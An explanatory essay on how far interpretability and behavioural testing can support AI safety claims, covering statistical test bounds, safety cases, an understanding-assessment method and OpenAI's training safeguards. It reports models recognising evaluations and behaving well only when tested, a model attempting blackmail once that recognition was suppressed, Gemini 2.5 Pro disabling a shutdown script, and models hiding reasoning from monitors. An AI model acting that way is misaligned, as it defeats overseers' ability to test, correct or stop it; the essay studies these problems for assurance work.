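Circuit researchers usually measure how much of one chosen behaviour a circuit reproduces. In 2026, Barez and colleagues gave 60–80% of the variation as the typical figure. A commenter on Nanda's post guessed that the best explanations covered 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. In January 2026, ARC could say what 5 of the 16 neurons did in a network with 432 parameters.

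None of these figures measures what an assessor wants to know, which is the share of a model's possible harmful behaviour that the developer has ruled out. A circuit that reproduces 80% of the variation in refusals on ordinary requests might account for all or none of the refusals on requests from a skilled attacker. Barez and colleagues add that a readable explanation must simplify the network, and that what is lost is hard to measure because nobody understands the network well enough to compare it with the explanation.

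### False confidence

Barez and colleagues think the most insidious risk of interpretability may be that people come to believe a model is safe because they have analysed certain circuits. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit. (The 30% is invented, since nobody can measure this yet.)

That evidence would be weak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model contains such a circuit, that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. An unsuccessful search of 30% of the model lowers the chance only to about 7%. If the circuit is more likely to be in the parts that are hard to analyse, the chance falls even less.

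In another example, a safety team picks the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team has missed any features that contribute to deception but have harmless-sounding descriptions. Looking for suspicious features is a sensible start, but it favours the problems that are easiest to recognise.

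A search can also miss a deceptive mechanism if researchers study a readable substitute instead of the original network, because the original may have a mechanism that the substitute lacks.

Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of the model a team examined and with what tools. For example, the team could write that it found no deception circuit among the tenth of the components with the highest attribution scores, which would be accurate but much less reassuring than the unsupported claim that no such circuit exists.

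### What testing can establish

A developer who can't explain the whole model could simply test it many times. Suppose it fails on a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one in a thousand requests. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If the model failed one of them, the limit would rise to about 1.6 in a million, and the developer would need around 4.7 million tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down.

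Developers can automate millions of tests, so testing compares well with the current state of interpretability. But a service that answers a billion requests a day could fail a thousand times a day and stay within a limit of one failure per million answers.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, so three million rewordings of a thousand requests don't count as three million tests. And it assumes that every failure is detected. If an automatic grader misses half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles.

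The most important assumption is that future requests come from the same distribution as the tests. If one test request in ten thousand is dangerous, three million tests include only about 300 dangerous ones. A perfect record on those shows that the model fails on less than 1% of such requests, a much weaker bound than one in a million. The developer could test only dangerous requests, but the tests would still include only the ones the testers thought of.

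Testing can't realistically cover every case. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples it takes to certify that a learned function is exactly the intended one. Some functions need few, but for several types of circuit and network, giving the learner even slightly more capacity than it needs can make the number of examples grow exponentially. Large language models have far more capacity than most of their tasks need.

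Partial understanding could reduce the number of tests needed, just as ARC uses fewer runs by estimating independent events separately. If a harmful answer requires two safeguards to fail, several thousand tests of each could replace three million tests of the whole model. But the developer has to know that the same request won't get past both safeguards, which is again a claim about the whole system.

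### Models that recognise tests

All these figures depend on the assumption that a model treats a test like any other request. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

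Suppose a model recognises 99.9% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of three million tests, only about 3,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, so a perfect record limits the failure rate to one in a thousand instead of one in a million. The developer usually doesn't know which 3,000 those were, or even that there were so few.

Researchers at Anthropic dealt with the problem by changing Sonnet's activations. They compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete, but they still found misaligned behaviour that the ordinary tests had not revealed.

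The 8% is harder to interpret. The intervention only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if changing the activations caused some of the bad behaviour, and Google DeepMind considers ruling out such side effects a central difficulty of this kind of work. The chosen direction led the model to attempt blackmail, but several others stopped it from mentioning that it was in a test without having that effect. An assessor who saw results for just one of those other directions might have concluded that the model was fine.

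Looking inside a model only partly overcomes the limits of testing its behaviour. Amodei compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. A model's internal calculations do seem harder for it to fake than its answers. But its activations exist only while it is processing an input. If it makes harmful plans only after seeing a certain signal, its activations in tests without that signal won't contain those plans. The tendency to make them must be somewhere in the weights, but researchers can't yet identify it by examining the weights.

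Researchers also have trouble checking whether a deception detector works. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that they need examples in which they are reasonably confident that a model was strategically deceptive, and that they lack such examples. A detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss more careful deception.

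Even bad behaviour that looks deliberate can be hard to classify. Google DeepMind studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of mathematics problems, disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers found from its written reasoning that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. If they had used the earlier runs as examples of scheming to build a detector, it would have detected confusion instead.

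A commenter on Nanda's post gives a good reason to keep looking inside models anyway. Companies put much more effort into making a commercial model's answers sound friendly than into how its activations look, so internals may be more trustworthy in real products than they seem in academic comparisons. This advantage might not last, since Barez and colleagues warn that capable models could learn to store information in ways that resist analysis once people judge them by their internals.

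### Is complete understanding worth aiming for?

Amodei hopes eventually to give models a "brain scan" that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around refusals. He wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years. He did not want governments to mandate such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

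Neel Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to very reliable safeguards, for three main reasons. The methods make errors, researchers have no known right answers to compare their results with, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent. He thinks people have rightly been strict about the flaws of behavioural tests but less strict about those of interpretability. He doesn't expect either to be highly reliable for systems much more intelligent than people without a major breakthrough, perhaps by AI researchers. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, but added, "I also don't think anything else is going to be able to provide it."

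Nanda and Amodei disagree less than they seem to, because they are setting different standards. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, while Amodei wants to detect *most* problems. A scan that caught 90% of serious flaws would meet Amodei's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard. A clean result from such a scan would be very useful, but it wouldn't justify saying that a model will never do something.

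Nanda's team has since given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to make them reproduce a model's activations with less error, and found that nobody could say how small the error had to be. The team learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on their features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this turned out to be mostly false.

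The team now starts with a practical problem, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and tries the simplest methods first. It argues in a companion piece that interpretability can be very useful without near-complete understanding, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 is a good example.

Critics worry that this approach will miss the most valuable discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do this before they had their theories. Researchers might also drop any work that doesn't quickly improve a score, including work that would have taught them how models reason. The team replies that researchers can still follow their curiosity, as long as they limit the time and eventually test what they find on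 a definite task. It also accepts that complete reverse-engineering is one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop working on it.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, argued for the ambitious approach in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, he wants explanations that pass strict tests of whether each circuit is necessary and sufficient, but he agrees that current tools are far from providing a comprehensive understanding. Some researchers hope to reach one by training networks that are easier to read from the start, for instance by forcing most of the weights to be zero. The Google DeepMind team sees no sign that this will become efficient enough for the largest models.

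Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical of the ambitious approach than any of these. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that researchers have spent years on it with little to show, and that a model may be too complex for anyone to compress its workings into an account that people can grasp. They prefer to study a model from the top down, by looking for large patterns of activations that correspond to things like honesty, much as forecasters study weather fronts instead of individual molecules. (Hendrycks had helped to develop methods of this kind.)

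Their argument about complexity doesn't apply to ARC's explanations, because people wouldn't need to understand them. Top-down methods also don't help us get from understanding part of a model to a claim about all of its behaviour, because a pattern that tracks honesty in most conversations may fail in an important one. The pragmatic approach has more to offer than the ambitious one for decisions that people have to make this year. But nobody can use it to show that a model never does something, and its supporters don't claim otherwise.

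### When a claim needs a mechanism

Barez and colleagues think that mechanistic analysis is most needed for finding intentions that a model's outputs hide, verifying that a model lacks a capability, and providing guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. But partial explanations are least adequate for these purposes. A team that has explained 80% of a behaviour can be fairly confident about how the model usually produces it, but can't rule out that the model has other ways of producing it.

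Barez and colleagues also consider whether people would need to understand a model if they could guarantee its safety by other means. Better training might eventually prevent the failures that researchers now have to look for inside the network, but Barez and colleagues report no agreement on whether it will. For the near future, they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that tests miss, though they say the assumption that understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

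### The comparison with medicines

Medicine seems to show that people can rely on a treatment without knowing how it works. Alex John London notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. He thinks medical AI systems should have to be shown to be accurate in careful tests, and that demanding an explanation as well could deprive patients of more accurate systems.

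Medicine also shows the risk of relying on partial understanding. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so in the 1980s doctors gave many patients drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, as doctors believed, but they also affected the heart in other ways, and the overall result became clear only in a trial that counted deaths. A developer who understands a model's refusal circuit could similarly be wrong about the model's overall behaviour, so testing is still necessary even when the explanation of the circuit is good.

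Drug trials have the same statistical limits as tests of AI systems. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the drug might still cause it in up to one patient in a thousand. Trials also provide little evidence about people unlike those in them. Thalidomide seemed safe as a sedative for adults in the 1950s, but it caused severe malformations in thousands of children whose mothers took it during pregnancy.

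In other ways, drug trials are much better evidence than tests of an AI model. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends, which a patient's liver can't do. Some users of a chat model also spend days looking for a prompt that gets around its refusals, whereas nobody searches the population for the patient a drug would harm most. Doctors can keep adding to what they know about lithium because it is the same substance it was fifty years ago. But developers replace their models every few months and sometimes update them in between, and, as Barez and colleagues note, the old test results then describe a model that is no longer running.

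Harm from a drug usually builds up one patient at a time, so regulators have a chance to notice it and withdraw the drug. But a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, and a prompt that exploits it can spread around the world in a day. If the flaw lets someone make a weapon, even one failure may be unacceptable.

London was writing about systems that help with medical decisions. Such a system has a narrow task, patients have no reason to trick it, and doctors often find out later whether it was right. His comparison is a good one for a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. A large trial in the hospitals that will use the program is probably better evidence than a diagram of its circuits. A trial of whether a general assistant would help someone make a weapon would be as informative only if testers recruited people as determined and skilled as the worst real users and kept the assistant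 from recognising that it was in a trial.

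## Using understanding in a decision to deploy

The people who decide whether to release a model have test results, perhaps an explanation of part of the model, and a list of precautions, but rarely a trial as good as those regulators require for medicines. Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear power combine their test results, explanations and precautions in a safety case, and AI developers have begun to do the same.

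### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic adopted a definition from the UK AI Safety Institute that also requires the case to be "comprehensible". They thought it was probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, and hoped instead for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

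*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this assistant does not give useful help with making weapons". Evidence could be the assistant's answers to 3,000 dangerous requests. The argument is the reason to think the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it might be that the 3,000 requests resemble those that real users will send and that the graders recognise a harmful answer. People often leave the argument unstated, so it is easy to overlook.

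A defeater is a reason that would undermine the case if it were true. For example, if the assistant recognised the 3,000 requests as a test, its answers would be weak evidence of how it treats real users. Another defeater is that the tests miss failures that appear in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees using a new long-running model saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Anyone who argues from good test results to safe use now has to explain why their own tests don't have similar gaps.

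A developer can use a claim of understanding as evidence about the model in a safety case. For example, a study of a refusal circuit might support the claim that the model recognises dangerous requests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues list such mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, along with test results, formal proofs and records from real use. But they warn that engineers' traditional safety arguments, which rely on understanding each component, can't be fully applied to large neural networks.

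Understanding can also be required of the person who decides whether to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. This requirement is separate from the evidence about the model. A chief executive could approve a model because of an excellent circuit study they don't understand, or reject one because they understand its safety case well enough to see that it is weak.

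### Four things to understand

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a method for checking whether the person who decides understands enough, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. That is no longer a safe assumption, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write documents that seem coherent even if nobody has thought them through.

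They illustrate the method with RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots share workspaces with people. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The person who decides has to understand four things:

- The safety justification, which consists of the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe.
- The system in its context. At RobotCorp this includes the agent, its permissions, the people who check its code, and the physical controls on the robots.
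- The decision and what follows if it is wrong.
- The choice of that decision over the alternatives. RobotCorp could also speed up its programmers by training them better or buying them better tools.

Barrett and colleagues treat the last item as a condition that must be met before deployment. An executive could fully understand how to deploy the agent safely and still be wrong to deploy it, if better tools would be almost as useful and much less risky.

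### The Understanding Basis

The first of the method's two documents, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for this decision. Experts on the system write it by extending an ordinary safety case and check it in several ways.

The experts first check that the case is internally coherent. Its conclusion has to follow from its premises, it has to survive a deliberate search for defeaters, and any remaining doubts have to be small enough to accept. The experts then check external coherence by comparing the case with other sources and explaining any surprising differences. They also look for signs that the case is coherent only because somebody suppressed awkward facts, played down dissent, or drew the boundary of the system too narrowly.

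A case can be coherent and still false, so its claims also need to rest on trustworthy evidence, which Barrett and colleagues call tethering. This is probably the most important of the checks, and its absence is the easiest to miss in a polished document.

Finally, the experts look for felicitous falsehoods, which in Elgin's account of understanding are idealisations that are false but true enough for the purpose. Ordinary assumptions, by contrast, may turn out to be true. One example of a felicitous falsehood is "The model has a single switch for refusals", which is certainly false. If a developer relies on it to claim that turning the switch on will stop every dangerous answer, the idealisation becomes a defeater.

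### The Personal Understanding Statement

The decision-maker then writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. Its main claim is that they understand enough to decide on the basis of the first document. They must support this claim by showing five abilities for each of the four things they need to understand. The tests below are based on those Barrett and colleagues devised for RobotCorp, but apply to a chat model's refusals.

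| Ability | What the person has to do | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace why the main claims follow from the evidence | With the documents closed, reconstruct why the developer uses a filter as well as the model's own refusals |
| Explain | Put the case in their own words | Explain it to a colleague, who then has to restate it correctly |
| Predict | Work out what would follow from a change | Write down which claims would fail if the filter missed half of all harmful answers |
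| Challenge | Find defeaters and overstretched idealisations | Find the errors that an expert has planted in the case |
| Revise | Work out how the case would have to change | Name a result that would reverse the recommendation |

Nobody can reconstruct and defend every part of a large safety case. Barrett and colleagues therefore distinguish direct grasp, where a person can do this for a given part, from warranted deference, where the person knows what the part is for and has good reasons to trust whoever produced it. The person must state those reasons. "Our interpretability team checked it" would not be enough, but the team's record in blind audits might be.

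Deference can also form a chain. A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If an important concern has, say, an independent 10% chance of being lost at each of the three handovers, it reaches the chief executive only about 73% of the time. Barrett and colleagues leave open how an executive without technical expertise could show that such a chain deserves trust.

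### Recording what nobody understands

The statement also contains a register of gaps. For each item, the person records how well they grasp it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on grasping it. They can leave a gap alone if the decision doesn't depend on closing it. Otherwise, they have to close it, justify relying on somebody else, or decline to decide.

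A register for the approval of a chat model might contain these entries:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the word "kill" or the snake caused the Python refusal | Partially | No, because the refusal costs a user only a minute | Record it |
| How the separate safety filter works internally | Its role only | No, only its measured error rate matters | Record it |
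| How the researchers chose replacement activations when they tested the refusal circuit | Its role only | Yes, because the choice can change the score | Rely on an outside reviewer, and state why |
| Whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Welsh | Not at all | Yes | Test it, or exclude Welsh from the claim |
| What the rest of the network does when a dangerous request is calmly worded | Not at all | Yes, if the claim depends on the circuit | Narrow the claim, or don't approve the model |

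One participant in the RobotCorp trial recorded that they understood the role of Gemini 2.5's internal architecture but didn't need to know its details. This is reasonable if RobotCorp relies on checks outside the model and those checks work. An executive may therefore understand enough to approve a system even if no one can explain its network.

Barrett and colleagues also ask the person to record any unease. Unease is a reason to look harder for defeaters, and if it remains after the search, it counts as a defeater itself. In the same trial, a participant noticed that five controls each closed a different gap with nothing obviously missing, and became wary because the case seemed so complete. Using unease this way is better than treating satisfaction as evidence, since in the invented figures for 1,000 models, a team learned more from confusion than from a sense of understanding.

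### What the trials showed

A team of four, whose backgrounds included safety engineering and philosophy, spent 12 weeks on the RobotCorp trial. They began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm inside Google. This case was of little use to RobotCorp, partly because an earlier review had assumed that "severe" meant more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The case also relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model.

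The team couldn't make a convincing case for deployment, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy to whether to invest further in safeguards. They also widened the system to include the robots and the process for checking code. When they compared their case with official British guidance on employees who turn against their employers, they found risks they had missed, such as an AI agent helping a malicious employee become more skilled. Several serious defeaters remained, including the possibility that the agent might act faster than people could respond and the fact that nobody had derived the target of one in 10,000 in the case's main claim.

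In the second trial, which was more of a sketch, the team considered how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. Their case has to rest on theory and indirect evidence because there is no particular system to measure. The team found that they could still use the method to identify the less justified parts of the argument.

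The team devised tests for the people making the decision, but nobody took them, so the trials provide no evidence that the tests can distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who have only read it carefully. Barrett and colleagues regard the changes to RobotCorp's plans as their main finding, because the method led to better engineering. But one of them had invented the method, the company was fictional, and no other team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case. Four capable people who spent 12 weeks looking for problems might have found most of them without the method.

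A better trial would give the tests to one group of officials who had worked through the case with its authors and another who had read only a summary. If both groups scored equally well, the tests would be useless.

### Evidence from inside models in practice

Developers already combine evidence about a model's internals with tests of its behaviour, but they seldom base a decision on the internal evidence alone. For example, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested in order to check its perfect score on alignment tests.

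In a safety case, the misaligned behaviour they found would be a defeater for that score. Evidence from a model's internals is probably most useful as a defeater at present, because one telling pattern of activations can undermine a reassuring result, while finding nothing suspicious in part of a model does little to support one. If the experiment had not changed Sonnet's behaviour, there would have been one less reason to distrust the tests, but the claim that the model was safe would still have rested on them.

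OpenAI also depends on more than one kind of evidence. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relies heavily on isolating models from the internet. It also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. Written reasoning is easier to read than activations, but it can leave out what influenced the model, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

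Outsiders are starting to get access to some of this evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. Another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
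2. Strong tests do not elicit such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These are much easier to assess than a general claim to understand the models, but they still depend on what OpenAI provides. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

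### OpenAI's proposal for training

A model can cause harm before anyone decides to release it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

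*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarises the guidelines' technical measures. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and stop further work when such recognition reaches set thresholds. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans. Records of what agents do should be tamper-proof. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later decision to deploy.

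Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*) that the leaders responsible for a run would also be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

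In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the proposal a good aspirational list and thinks carrying it out in full would be a great improvement. But he worries about arguments that rely on listing risks, and doubts that all these measures together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The vetoes are also weak if reviewers understand the safety case badly, because they will probably veto the wrong runs, or none. OpenAI could strengthen this part of its plan by having each reviewer predict the effect of a change to the case, or find a planted error in it, before the vote.

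### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the people who oversee a high-risk system in use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The provider must design the system so that these people can properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, override the output, and stop the system.

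An overseer could meet this standard without knowing how the network works. Knowing that the program underrates applicants who have taken a career break would be more useful than knowing which neurons are responsible. The requirement is closer to the abilities Speith and colleagues describe than to a mechanistic explanation. It applies to overseers rather than the executives who approve a release, and a general chat model isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful.

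The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

### A worked assessment

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a programming assistant to the public. The safety case contains the sentence, "We understand how the model refuses dangerous requests, so it will not help anyone make a weapon."

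The assessor first specifies the claim. The system is one version of the network, with its system prompt and a separate filter. The property is that two chemists judge its answers to give no useful help with making a chemical weapon. The inputs are single requests in English without uploaded files, so the claim is much narrower than one about anyone who might use the system.

The developer has found a circuit that preserves 85% of the model's tendency to refuse, averaged over 2,000 requests, most of them alarmingly worded. This is a mechanistic explanation of the network's refusals on typical requests. It doesn't cover the filter, and because the 85% figure is an average, it can't support a claim that something "will not" happen.

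The head of safety, who will sign the approval, doesn't understand the circuit herself and relies on three researchers who do. When the assessor asks her what would happen if the filter failed, she correctly answers that the network's own refusals would be the only protection left. But she had mistaken the 85% figure for the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. The assessor records this in the register as a gap in understanding that the decision depends on, and the head of safety can't sign until she has closed it.

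The assessor then looks for a test that the explanation could fail. The researchers say the circuit detects danger, but detecting alarming wording would fit the original requests almost as well. Outside chemists therefore write 300 dangerous requests in calm laboratory language. The researchers predict in writing that the network will refuse all of them. With the filter switched off, it refuses 279, so they are right 93% of the time. Outsiders who know similar models but have never seen the circuit predict 285 of the 300 responses correctly, or 95%, so studying the circuit gave the researchers no advantage on these requests.

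To check whether the network had recognised the test, the researchers suppress the activations associated with being tested and run the requests again. This time the network refuses 276. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the assessor has found no sign that the network refused because it was being tested, although the suppression may have only partly worked.

The explanation does not account for the 21 requests that the network answered. The filter blocks 20 of those answers and lets one through. With one failure in 300 requests, the developer can be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than about 1.6% of requests like these. The system also clearly depends heavily on the filter for calmly worded requests, so the developer shouldn't change the filter without repeating the test.

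Whether this is tolerable depends on who will use the assistant. At a failure rate of 1.6%, someone making 50 independent attempts would have about a 55% chance of getting useful help at least once. The true rate may be much lower, but the evidence doesn't rule out 1.6%, and the harm could be enormous. The assessor therefore refuses a public release. She would consider a limited release to programmers at named companies if the developer suspends each account after its first blocked request about weapons. The developer would first have to test how well the suspension works.

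The developer replaces its original sentence with two: "With its filter on, this version of the assistant gave useful help with one of 300 calmly worded requests about chemical weapons. Our circuit explains most of the network's refusals only when the request is worded alarmingly."
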